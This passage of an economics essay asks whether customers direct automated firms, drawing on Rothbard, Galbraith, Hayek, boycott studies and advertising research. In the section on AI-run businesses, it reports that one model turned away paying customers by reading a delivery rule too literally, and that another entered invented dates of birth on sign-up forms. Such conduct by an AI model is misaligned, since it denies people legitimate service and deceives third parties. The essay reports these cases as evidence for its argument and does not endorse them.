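Hutt answered that a producer who keeps something for his own enjoyment is acting as a consumer, so consumers still rule. Rothbard replied that this makes the claim true by definition and hides the important question of whether the buyer or the producer gets his way. Hutt also accepted producers holding back for pleasure but condemned holding back to raise the price. Rothbard doubted this distinction, since someone who works fewer hours at a higher rate gets both leisure and money, and nobody else can tell how much each mattered to him.

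Human producers spend money on their own satisfaction. Conlon and Schwardmann found that 81 percent of the game designers in their study would pay to have their game posted on a public website where other participants could find it. An automated bakery has no baker who prefers making brioche or wants Mondays off. An owner may still let personal taste affect what the bakery makes, but if the owner wants only profit, the gap Rothbard identified between what buyers pay for and what a producer makes should shrink.

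It could reopen through the habits of the AI model in charge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even with frequent help from staff. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. This resembles a worker choosing leisure over income, but it is weak evidence that sleeping lost them money, because the busier agents earned nothing either.

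In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five small businesses and ran them with real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and that all 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the AI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. It read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned paying customers away. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. It also refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon made dates up.

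So Rothbard's objection returns in a different form. People who wanted to buy couldn't, so it doesn't matter here whether Astra had anything like a preference. Some of these habits are good, and most people would be glad of a firm that won't lie on forms, but the habits didn't come from customers. To the extent that Anthropic trained Fable to be honest, the firm's honesty reflects Anthropic's influence.

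Mises would expect competition to remove any habit that costs a firm money. He says that every departure from what buyers want reduces profit, whether it comes from choice, error or bad judgment. But competition can remove a habit only if some rival lacks it. Human bakers differ in their tastes, so a baker who hates rye leaves an opening for one who likes it. If every bakery in a region ran on the same AI model, they could all share the same habit, and none would lose customers to the others because of it. The three models in Andon Labs' test behaved quite differently, so competition between firms using different models could still remove such habits.

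Over a period as short as three days, profit can also be a poor guide to what buyers want. The business with the smallest loss, $18, made no sales, while the one with the largest, $503, printed funeral programmes and made two. Software that learned only from those figures might learn to stop offering anything for sale. Profit and loss would be a better guide over a much longer period with many more sales.

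### Two shops that lose money and stay open

Andon Market, one of Andon Labs' two best-known businesses, opened in San Francisco in April 2026, run by an AI agent called Luna. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff.

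Andon Market stocks books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. Its home page calls Luna the owner and states a belief in "the analog". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found soap dispensers, random paperbacks and few snacks, and thought the shop sold nothing useful. Luna may have misjudged what the neighbourhood wanted, a risk any new shop takes.

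KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna expected to be profitable within three months, though the founders thought that unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's website thirteen days after it opened, acknowledged that curiosity about the AI would not keep the shop going through a three-year lease. By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that two customers came in during the first hour of his shift, took free pins and stickers, and bought nothing.

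People still do much of the work. Andon Labs employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay. The clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist, and he sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan reports that it did so only after the company told it to look up its own attendance policy. Humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

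The café in Stockholm has done no better. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that it had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its original $21,000 or so. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, but some had gone on supplies that no customer's order required. Landymore lists 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and an Andon Labs employee suggested that the AI had lost track of what it had already ordered. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

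Tuutti reported that in November the cost of the AI alone still used up the café's takings on many days, leaving nothing for food, rent or wages. Since April, these two shops have been spending money that customers won't pay back, which Mises says business owners aren't free to do. The money comes from Andon Labs, which has other reasons to keep them open. It studies how AI agents behave, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except as marketing for the startup.

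The shops are experiments, so their losses don't show that automated firms in general will be able to ignore what customers want. Ordinary startups also lose money for years while investors wait for a return. But a firm's budget determines how long it can keep selling things few people want. Andon Market used up $40,000 in about five months, and at that rate the remaining $60,000 would last another seven or eight months, even if Andon Labs added nothing to it.

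## What purchases do not reach in a firm's conduct

A bakery that needs every sale still does much besides selling bread. Suppose the automated bakery pays a lobbyist to keep the council from licensing market stalls. It also makes the mill wait ninety days for payment, sells its customers' shopping records to an insurer, and has reserved most of the spare capacity on the local power line for its ovens. It employs no workers, but its terms affect what the miller can pay hers. These are all forms of power over the town, and anyone who attributes that power to the customers has to explain how buying bread directs it.

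### One yes for everything the bakery does

A shopper can't buy a bakery's bread and turn down its lobbying. Suppose a loaf is worth $6 to her and costs $4, and she would pay 50 cents a week to have the lobbying stop. Even if she subtracts the full 50 cents from the value of the loaf, she is still $1.50 better off buying it. If all 1,000 customers feel as she does, they would together pay $500 a week to end the lobbying, yet the bakery would sell just as many loaves as if they all approved of it.

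Firms can break up some of these bundles. *Ethical Consumerism* (MacDonald and Barry, 2018) gives the example of people who pay more for fair-trade coffee and so choose something about the growers' terms along with the coffee. The bakery could likewise charge ten cents less to customers who let it keep their shopping records. But it lobbies the council once, for the whole firm, so it can't offer customers a choice between a loaf with the lobbying and a loaf without it. Its hold on the power line is also the same for every customer.

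Buyers also need to know what a firm is doing before they can respond to it. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) collects 116 occasions between 2011 and early 2022 on which US firms took a public stand on a divisive issue such as gun control or abortion. Conway and Boxell found most of these by looking for spikes in news coverage and web searches, so the list leaves out stands that nobody reported. Even so, only about 3 percent of consumers noticed the median stance. Even fewer would probably know about the bakery's payment terms.

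People who did notice changed their spending. Conway and Boxell used card data covering about a fifth of US consumption, and compared each firm's sales with a forecast based mainly on sales at other firms. They looked separately at cardholders who had donated to causes on either side. When 25 percent of consumers had heard of a firm's stance, donors who agreed with the firm spent 19 percent more there in the following month, and donors who disagreed spent 12 percent less. The gap narrowed but remained a year later. Total revenue rose by about 3 percent in the first month, with no clear effect after that.

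These reactions are large, but they come from the most committed buyers and concern a stance far better known than most. If the effect is proportional to awareness, as Conway and Boxell assume, the median stance would cost a firm only about 1.4 percent of its sales to the donors who opposed it.

### What leaving a seller tells it

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways unhappy customers can affect a firm. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Exit is simple and hard for a firm to ignore because it reduces revenue, but it gives the firm almost no information about why customers left. If 30 shoppers stop coming, the bakery loses $102 a week, but the lost sales don't show whether they disliked the price, the crust or the lobbying. The bakery's software might well respond to a protest about lobbying by cutting the price of white bread.

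Hirschman saw that customers' exits can cancel out. If every bakery in the region sells its customers' records, people who object will move from one to another, and each bakery will gain about as many customers as it loses. No bakery's revenue falls, so none has a reason to stop. He also worried that the customers who care most about quality leave first, so the firm no longer hears the complaints that might have led it to improve.

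Customers who speak up can tell a firm details about what they want that it could not learn from cancelled subscriptions. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to, some of them organised to keep it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorises their demands. They wanted continued access to the model, more control over which model they used, and proper explanations of major changes. Some also wanted institutions to recognise long-term relationships between people and AI systems.

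An automated firm could read every message its customers send at very little cost, which may make voice more useful than it was in Hirschman's day. But a customer who would never leave can only ask for changes, and Hirschman thought voice worked best when the firm knew that customers might leave.

### Two boycotts in the shopping data

A boycott combines exit and voice, since people leave together and announce why. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters responded with a "buycott", buying more to reward the firm. *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase data to measure the combined effect. The boycott got more attention in the media and online than the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22 percent.

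The increase in Goya's sales disappeared within three weeks. It had reached 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties, but Latino households, Goya's core customers, hardly reacted. Liaukonytė and colleagues suggest that brand loyalty and switching costs kept experienced customers from changing what they bought. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties outlasted the buycott, continuing for up to eight weeks.

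It is hard to isolate the effect of politics on these figures. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on “Frontiers”*, point out that the chief executive had just announced a large gift to food banks, and that Trump and his daughter then posed with Goya products, which may simply have worked as advertising. They also think the organisers had more reason to want the chief executive censured or dismissed than to hurt the company. Goya's board did censure him less than six months later. If the campaign caused this, it worked through bad publicity, because sales had gone up.

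The boycott of Bud Light was far more effective. It began in April 2023, after the beer brand worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney on a promotion. Harvard Business Review's *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) used purchases by a panel of 150,000 US households. It put sales about 28 percent below earlier years in the first three months of the boycott, and 32 percent down in the last quarter of 2023.

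A second study, Aljoscha Janssen's *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), identified 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022, and compared changes in their purchases with those of other households. These committed drinkers cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37 percent and replaced roughly half of the lost volume with other beer. Morris (2024) reported in *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales, has slipped* that by July 2024 the brand had dropped from first place in the US market to third.

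Drinkers could easily switch from Bud Light because other light beers taste much the same. Funded organisers also sent text alerts, which made it easier for people to act together. Shops then gave the brand less shelf space, which probably reduced sales even to people who had no objection to it.

Within weeks of the Bud Light boycott, Anheuser-Busch confirmed that two marketing executives were on leave, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), and its advertising turned to traditional American themes. NOTUS's *How Bud Light Won Back MAGA* (2026) describes a broader change in the brand's approach to political influence. This is good evidence that buyers can sometimes influence a firm's politics. However, the boycott began over a promotion, which a firm runs to please buyers. An objection to what the brewer paid for barley would have been a harder test of their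 influence.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, targeted conduct much further from the product. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign to records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. The organisers had about 17,000 pledges at that stage. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War while the department's talks with Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, were breaking down.

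The first reaction was large. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which also show US downloads falling 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday. TechYes (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413 percent higher than a year earlier in March and 132 percent higher in April. ChatGPT's user base still grew, but more slowly. QuitGPT said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that this total included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. Some of those who did leave had never paid, and their leaving may have reduced OpenAI's computing costs.

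Market shares give a better idea of the lasting effect. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users in the US falling from 45.3 percent in January to 38.1 percent in April. But *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) had already reported a fall from 69.1 to 45.3 percent over the previous year. The share fell about 2 points a month before the contract and 2.4 points a month around it, so most of the decline might have happened anyway.

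The rise of Anthropic's Claude is stronger evidence that the campaign changed people's behavior. Its share rose from roughly 4 percent in February to 10 percent in March, by Apptopia's count, and reached 13.1 percent in April, while Google's Gemini stayed near 25 percent. But measured by the visits that chatbots send to other websites, Claude slipped back slightly in April, according to TechRadar (2026).

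OpenAI changed the contract within days. A March 2 update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes new wording against domestic surveillance of people in the US, including surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. According to the update, intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". But OpenAI kept the contract and did not publish it, so The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the new limits were binding.

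OpenAI faced pressure from its own employees as well as its customers. The Decoder notes that employees had publicly questioned the deal, and the company gave way before it could have known how much revenue it would lose. Conway and Boxell found that the views of employees and customers were among the best predictors of which side a firm took on a social issue. A fully automated firm has no employees to object, so full automation would remove one of the main human pressures behind the conduct they studied.

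Cancelling could do even less about the donations that started the QuitGPT campaign, because Greg Brockman had already made them. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that he had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for AI deregulation. By then, QuitGPT had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel.

### Whether silence shows consent

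Most ChatGPT users stayed, and a defender of consumer sovereignty can reply that people who know what a firm does and keep buying from it can't object very much, as Rothbard argued about monopoly prices. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, made a similar point in October 2026 about people who oppose data centres or AI in general: "They're using it" (quoted in TechSpot, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026). The same people may still vote against a data centre near their homes.

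How much a purchase shows about a buyer's objection to a firm's conduct depends on what she would lose by leaving and how likely leaving is to change that conduct. Suppose the shopper who gains $2 from each loaf sees one chance in 1,000 that skipping a week would end the lobbying. Skipping makes sense for her only if ending the lobbying is worth more than $2,000 to her, so buying the loaf shows only that her objection is worth less than that, not that she consents. If a shop across the street sells almost the same loaf and she would lose only 5 cents by switching, the figure drops to $50. Continued buying is therefore stronger evidence of a weak objection in a market like light beer, where close substitutes are available, than in a town with one bakery.

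Customers would give up much less if they acted together. Suppose the lobbying brings the bakery $100 a week, and losing 30 customers costs it $102. Those 30 people could make the lobbying unprofitable by giving up a total of $60 worth of benefit a week. In return, they would win something that all 1,000 customers value at $500. But each of them would do best if 30 others went without bread. They would also have to find one another, agree on a demand, and convince the bakery that they would return if it stopped. Bronnenberg and Dubé likewise note that people are reluctant to join real boycotts unless they expect enough others to take part.

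Software can make some of this easier. *Out of Site* (2019) presents a browser tool that pushes targeted companies down the search results of boycotters who are "confused and uncertain" about what to avoid. The tool helps people who already have a list of targets, but the town wouldn't have learned about the lobbyist from it.

So the defender's reply works for conduct that buyers know about and can easily avoid. It fails for most of what the bakery does beyond selling its products, because even people who strongly object to that conduct have good reason to keep buying.

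### Political pressure without a vote

Hussain doubted that customers should always use their buying power, even if they could organise easily. In a 2012 article he argued that consumers who use it to change society can become a kind of vigilante, imposing their own view of what is right instead of going through democratic procedure. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the question of whether, if buyers may press companies to treat animals better, they may also press pharmacies not to stock products they disapprove of.

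Hussain did not object to people shopping on price and quality. But Matsuo (2023) explains that he proposed standards modelled on lawmaking for shoppers who seek social change. Roughly, these shoppers should deliberate openly, represent people beyond their own circle, and treat their campaign as a step towards legislation.

The dispute over OpenAI's contract shows why someone might share his worry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon held that it should handle national security under the law, without a private company dictating terms. If that is a fair complaint about a company, it also applies to its subscribers, whom nobody elected and many of whom may not be American.

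Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, reply that Hussain's position is incoherent. In the bakery's town, for example, it would let shoppers who want the cheapest loaf put the mill out of business without consulting anyone, but require shoppers who club together to save the mill to meet democratic standards first. Yet the shoppers who want the cheapest loaf affect the miller at least as much. Matsuo also defends a restrained form of consumer pressure, partly because governments struggle to regulate companies that operate across borders.

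Customers have another answer when a firm lobbies. The bakery already spends money from bread sales to influence the council, so a shopper who stops buying there because of the lobbying is withdrawing her money from politics. That is a reasonable ground for a boycott even on Hussain's view of democracy, but it does not support the campaign against the pharmacy.

### The conduct that customers can claim

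Customers' pressure can be human influence without being legitimate. A boycott that makes a firm change course is human influence even if the people behind it had no right to impose their view. The difficulty for the customer basis is that such pressure changes very little of what a firm does.

Customers can fairly claim to influence the range and quality of a firm's products and, where it has rivals, its prices. They can also claim to influence conduct that the firm sells as a separate option, such as using local flour or selling a loaf without recording the purchase, provided the label is accurate. Bud Light's buyers deserve some credit for how the brand presented itself after the 2023 boycott, because they knew what they objected to and could easily buy another beer.

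Shoppers have a weaker claim to control the mill's payment terms, because their views don't affect the software's decisions until someone publicises those terms and enough shoppers care about them. Customers have even less control over lobbying and the hold on land and power. A bakery that seeks profit will lobby for as long as lobbying pays, and its customers affect whether it pays mainly through the small risk of a scandal.

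## Wants created by sellers, and what advertising can do

Customers have the strongest claim to control a firm when it comes to what it sells, since every rye loaf they buy gives the bakery a reason to bake more rye. But Galbraith's objection applies even here. If people ask for white bread because the bakery's advertising taught them to, their purchases only reflect what the bakery had already decided to sell.

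### The dependence effect

Galbraith (1958) first made this argument in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. He was attacking the belief that producing more stays urgent no matter how rich a society becomes. Its defenders could say that nobody can prove a rich man's envy of his neighbour's car hurts less than a poor man's hunger. Galbraith accepted this, so he instead asked where the wants came from.

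Galbraith's main premise is that a want can make production urgent only if it would exist without that production. He then argues that in rich societies production creates many of the wants it satisfies, which he calls the dependence effect. Some of this is unintended, because people see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, which he calls emulation. The rest is deliberate, because he thinks advertising's central purpose is to create desires that people did not have before. Producing more goods to satisfy these wants therefore only fills a gap that production itself created.

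Galbraith's concern is where wants come from, not whether they are strange or frivolous. He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. It makes sense to find him whatever he craves. But if he raised the demons himself, and they grow more demanding each time he feeds them, he might be better off getting rid of some demons than acquiring more goods.

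Suppose the town is content with 200 iced buns a week. The bakery advertises until people want 300, and then sells them 300. Production has risen by half and people spend more, but their wants are no better satisfied than before. Galbraith's formal conclusion is only that we can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production.

Galbraith's evidence that sellers create wants is mostly the amount they spend on advertising. A later edition of *The Affluent Society* puts the total for 1987 at about $110 billion. He adds that a hungry man doesn't need to be told he wants food, so a want that takes this much encouragement can't be very urgent. The spending shows that firms expect advertising to work, but they could be wrong.

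### Firms that manage their customers

In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) turned from what people gain from production to who decides what firms produce. He calls the usual assumption among economists, that instructions pass from the consumer to the market to the producer, the accepted sequence. In his revised sequence, a large firm plans what to make and then manages what people buy so that the plan succeeds. He summarized this in a 1998 introduction to *The Affluent Society* as "First you make the good, then you make the market."

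His explanation begins with technology. Complex products such as cars take years to develop and tie up a lot of money, so the companies that make them can't leave sales to chance. Large firms therefore keep their prices stable, usually without open agreement. But stable prices make swings in sales worse, because firms don't cut prices to win back buyers when demand falls. They therefore also need some control over how much people buy.

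Affluence makes that control possible. Nobody can persuade a starving man that he needs a circus more than bread, but a well-fed man is open to persuasion about circuses and different kinds of bread. Firms persuade him through advertising and by designing products and packaging around features that are easy to sell. When sales slip, a company tries new campaigns or designs until something works, and its rivals respond with their own. Galbraith expects this to settle into a rough balance, with each large firm keeping a fairly reliable share of the market.

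Many economists thought that such rivalry was simply wasteful, since each firm's advertising cancels out the others'. Galbraith disagreed, arguing that advertising as a whole draws spending towards the goods that firms advertise, and that even a company with no competitors would need to advertise because people could spend their money on something else. He also thought that constant praise of goods in general keeps people wanting more of them, and so willing to keep working to pay for them.

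He did not claim that firms have complete control. Anyone can ignore the advertising, and if enough people do, they can still force a producer to change. He said both sequences operate at once, like a reversible chemical reaction. His critics kept bringing up the Edsel, a radically designed Ford car that the public refused to buy, and he replied that it became notorious because such failures were so rare. One example can't settle that dispute, which depends on how often large firms' products fail.

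It can also be hard to tell whether a firm is following its customers or managing them. Galbraith opens one chapter with a passage from *Fortune* about the drug company Bristol-Myers, which usually began with consumer testing and market research, then considered possible advertising campaigns, and only then asked its laboratories for a product. He offers this as an example of demand management. But a company that studies buyers before designing a product also lets them influence the design. A firm can use market research to learn what people want or what will sway them, and it may learn both from the same survey.

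Part of Galbraith's theory doesn't carry over to an automated firm. In his account, the desire for secure and growing sales comes from the managers and specialists who run a large company, whom he calls the technostructure. An automated firm has no such people, but it may still have the other reason for managing demand, the high cost of changing its plans. Galbraith would probably still regard the bakery as an easy case for consumer sovereignty. He complains that economists illustrate their theory of the consumer with goods such as bread, tea and salt, which large corporations don't make or for which demand is unusually hard to manage.

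The American political scientist Charles Lindblom extended the worry from shoppers to voters in *Politics and Markets* (1977). According to a 1978 article in The New York Review of Books, he thought consumers have only loose control, if any, over where a firm builds its plants, what technology it adopts and how it organises its workforce. People who want a say in these decisions can turn to the government, but businesses far outspend everyone else in politics and also pay for advertising and educational materials that promote free enterprise. Lindblom called this "circularity", because business helps shape the preferences of the voters who are supposed to control it. Mobil Oil paid for an advertisement in The New York Times attacking the book.

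Shoppers in the town can't stop the bakery's lobbying by buying less bread, so the obvious alternative is voting. Circularity matters here because votes are a less independent check on the bakery if it can also pay to convince voters that market stalls are unhygienic. Votes still provide some check, as long as somebody else is free to argue for the stalls.

### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961) answered Galbraith's 1958 argument in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, published in the *Southern Economic Journal* that April. He accepts Galbraith's premise that people would not have most of their wants if nobody produced the things that satisfy them. He says that probably only the needs for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denies that this makes the learned wants unimportant, because by that reasoning all of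 human culture would be unimportant too.

Hayek tests the argument on literature. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and he admits that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry, and sometimes employ writers to do it. Here the process that satisfies the want also creates it, as Galbraith describes, but hardly anyone would conclude that literature is worthless.

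Galbraith's argument fails in its general form. It assumes that a person who acquires a want and then satisfies it ends up no better off than if she had never had it. That may be true of a craving that only makes her uncomfortable until she gives in to it, but it isn't true of someone who learns to enjoy Austen, because the novels do more than relieve a discomfort the publisher caused. So the origin of a want doesn't settle its worth, and we have to look at what satisfying it does for the person.

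Hayek also treats buying for status separately. He recalls Europeans who went hungry to keep up a respectable appearance. He says their choice may have been foolish, but it didn't show that their incomes were larger than they could use wisely. He suspects that Galbraith's real purpose was to justify making people spend their income on things the government approved of.

Hayek's most important point here is about the word "determine". He complains that Galbraith calls wants the "fruits" of production, or "dependent" on it, which suggests that producers determine what people want without quite saying so. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately do that. He denies that any producer can, and gives three reasons, each of which describes a brake on persuasion. Each can be restated as a condition that a particular market may or may not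 meet:

- Rival producers are trying to persuade the same people of different things. To check this for rye, find out whether anyone who would profit from selling rye is promoting it. Five bakeries that all find white bread cheaper to make might compete hard over whose white loaf people buy, and all discourage rye.
- Buyers can choose among the competing offers. The number of firms is not enough to establish this. It also matters how many offers a typical buyer sees before she decides, and who selects them for her.
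- Buyers learn from one another. Hayek thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon outweigh the harm. This requires that shoppers hear about their neighbours' real experience, and that the same seller hasn't already persuaded the neighbours.

Other people's example can also speed up persuasion. Hayek himself says that once producers have swayed some consumers, those consumers' example influences the rest. Galbraith called this process emulation and counted it as a cause of the trouble. If a few households give up rye because of the bakery's messages and their friends copy them, the bakery has influenced the friends at no extra cost. Other people's example slows persuasion only when some of them have tried the rye and liked it.

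Galbraith's later book also suggests that competing advertisers may stop one another from gaining much market share while together pushing buyers towards the kind of product they all sell. Hayek's claim that no single producer determines what people want can therefore be true even if producers as a group greatly influence it.

### Worth satisfying is not the same as directing

Galbraith and Hayek mainly argued about welfare, specifically whether it is worth producing goods to satisfy wants that production created. That argument doesn't settle whether a firm's power can be credited to its customers, which depends on how much control they have over the firm. Suppose the bakery gets a cheap supply of cardamom and gives away slices of cardamom bread until the town loves it. People may always be glad they tried it. But the bakery chose cardamom, so their later demand is weak evidence that they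 directed the bakery towards it. They do deserve credit for keeping the bread on the shelf, since they could have disliked the slices.

When customers' taste changes, a profit-seeking firm that can influence it will either follow the new taste or try to change it back, whichever costs less. The persuading bakery sent messages against rye because the messages cost $200 a week and switching to rye would have cost $500. If the messages had cost $600, the same software would have switched the bakery to rye. Customers' influence over what a firm makes therefore depends partly on how much it costs to change their minds.

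Automation could lower both the cost of changing products and the cost of changing people's minds. If software can change recipes overnight, the bakery has less reason to defend the old ones, and Galbraith's argument, which depends on long and expensive plans, becomes somewhat weaker. If software can also write and send messages for almost nothing, changing people's minds may get even cheaper. Which effect is larger will probably vary by industry.

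Political theorists have had a similar argument about voters. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that politicians can manufacture public opinion much as advertisers create demand, and concluded that the people do not really rule in a democracy. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because popular control depends on whether policy would change if people's opinions changed, and it might do so even when politicians helped form those opinions. Ingham makes an exception where a person or group has "dominating control" over public opinion, but argues that genuine political competition prevents this.

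His exception is close to what Hayek conceded about producers, and it is a sensible standard for firms too. A bakery's advertising cancels its customers' influence only to the extent that the bakery can reliably bring their taste back to whatever it prefers to bake; having some effect on them is not enough. How close sellers come to that is partly an empirical question.

### What television advertising does for 288 brands

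In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured how much television advertising raises sales of packaged goods such as food and drink. They started with the 500 brands with the largest sales in a set of US store records from 2010 to 2014, and could match 288 of them to television advertising records. The final data covered weekly sales in 12,671 stores.

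Firms advertise more where and when they expect people to buy, so comparing sales in places with more and less advertising would be misleading. Shapiro and colleagues instead used variation that comes from how companies buy television time. Companies buy as much as 80 percent of it well in advance and later often have to take whatever slots are left or cheap, so the exact timing and location of the advertisements are partly accidental. Shapiro and colleagues adjusted for differences between stores, seasons and months, and for the prices and advertising of competitors, then treated the remaining variation as if it were random. The results were almost the same when they compared stores in neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between television markets.

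They report an elasticity of advertising, the percentage change in current and later sales when a firm advertises one percent more. The median across brands was 0.014 and the average was 0.023. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Earlier reviews of published estimates found an average above 0.15, but researchers are more likely to publish large effects than small ones. Experiments from the 1980s that avoided this problem found an average of 0.05 for established products.

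An elasticity of 0.014 means that doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by about one percent. Suppose the bakery spends $100 a week on advertising and has lost 200 of its 1,000 customers because they want rye. If its advertising works as well as the median brand's, spending another $100 a week will sell about 8 more white loaves, which bring in only $27 after the cost of flour, so the bakery would do much better to bake some rye.

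Shapiro and colleagues estimated that for more than 80 percent of the brands they studied, the advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned. When they compared each brand's whole advertising schedule with no advertising, they estimated that about a third of the brands earned more from advertising than they spent on it, though this estimate was quite uncertain. They suggest that some managers overstate what advertising achieves to protect their careers, and that others believe the conventional wisdom that it works.

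These results support Hayek on the point he cared about most. If large companies with professional agencies can barely change sales of their own brands, they are far from determining what people want. The results also count against Galbraith's assumption that a firm with falling sales can nearly always find a selling formula that works, although his formulas included redesigning the product, which Shapiro and colleagues did not study.

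An automated firm might not repeat these mistakes. It would have no marketing manager with a job to protect, and its software could drop unprofitable campaigns and keep looking for profitable ones. For a tenth of the brands, the estimated elasticity was above 0.09. At 0.09, doubling the bakery's advertising would sell about 50 more loaves and easily pay for itself. Those high estimates are among the least precise, so some of them may be due to chance. But a better persuader could still beat the average for campaigns that human managers chose, and that average is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do by fitting its arguments to each buyer.

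The brands were also mostly well established. A shopper who has bought the same cereal for years has little to learn from another advertisement for it, and Galbraith thought advertising was especially important for launching new products. The checks Hayek described were all present too. Rival brands stood next to each other on the shelf, and shoppers could ask anyone what they tasted like. These checks may partly explain why advertising had little effect. If so, it could have much more effect in a market without them.

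More advertising by a brand's top competitor should reduce the brand's sales if advertising mainly moves buyers from one brand to another, and increase them if it mainly makes people want more of the product in general. Shapiro and colleagues found effects in both directions, centred close to zero. This gives no support to the idea that advertising usually enlarges the market for a whole type of product, at least within about a year. But the method compares stores with one another and removes changes that all of them share, so it would miss an effect that reached the whole country at once.

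### Nine years of Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has run an experiment in which a random 0.5 percent of users see no advertisements in their newsfeed, the main stream of posts. Facebook assigns users to a group when they join, and the assignment is permanent. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this experiment in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to test whether advertising makes Facebook less valuable to its users.

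A survey in March and April 2022 covered 53,083 Facebook users in thirteen countries. Each user saw an offer of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. A random few of those who accepted then received the offer for real, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Of these, 113 people stayed off Facebook for the month and were paid.

The median user who saw no advertisements would have wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook for a month, and the median user who saw them would have wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily have arisen by chance. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook, which might mean that the advertisements bored them or that they had clicked through to a shop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that advertisements either bother people very little or bring benefits, such as helping them discover products, that make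 up for the annoyance.

People who hated the advertisements enough to quit would have been missing from the survey, but this probably didn't distort the result much. Both groups had typically been on Facebook for more than eleven years, and their median membership differed by only 11 days. Five of the seven researchers worked during the research for Meta, which owns Facebook and earns its money from advertising. The study could also reliably detect only a difference of more than $3.18 a month, which was about Facebook's monthly revenue per user at the time. The harm to the typical user could therefore have been nearly as large as the company's revenue from the advertisements without the survey showing it.

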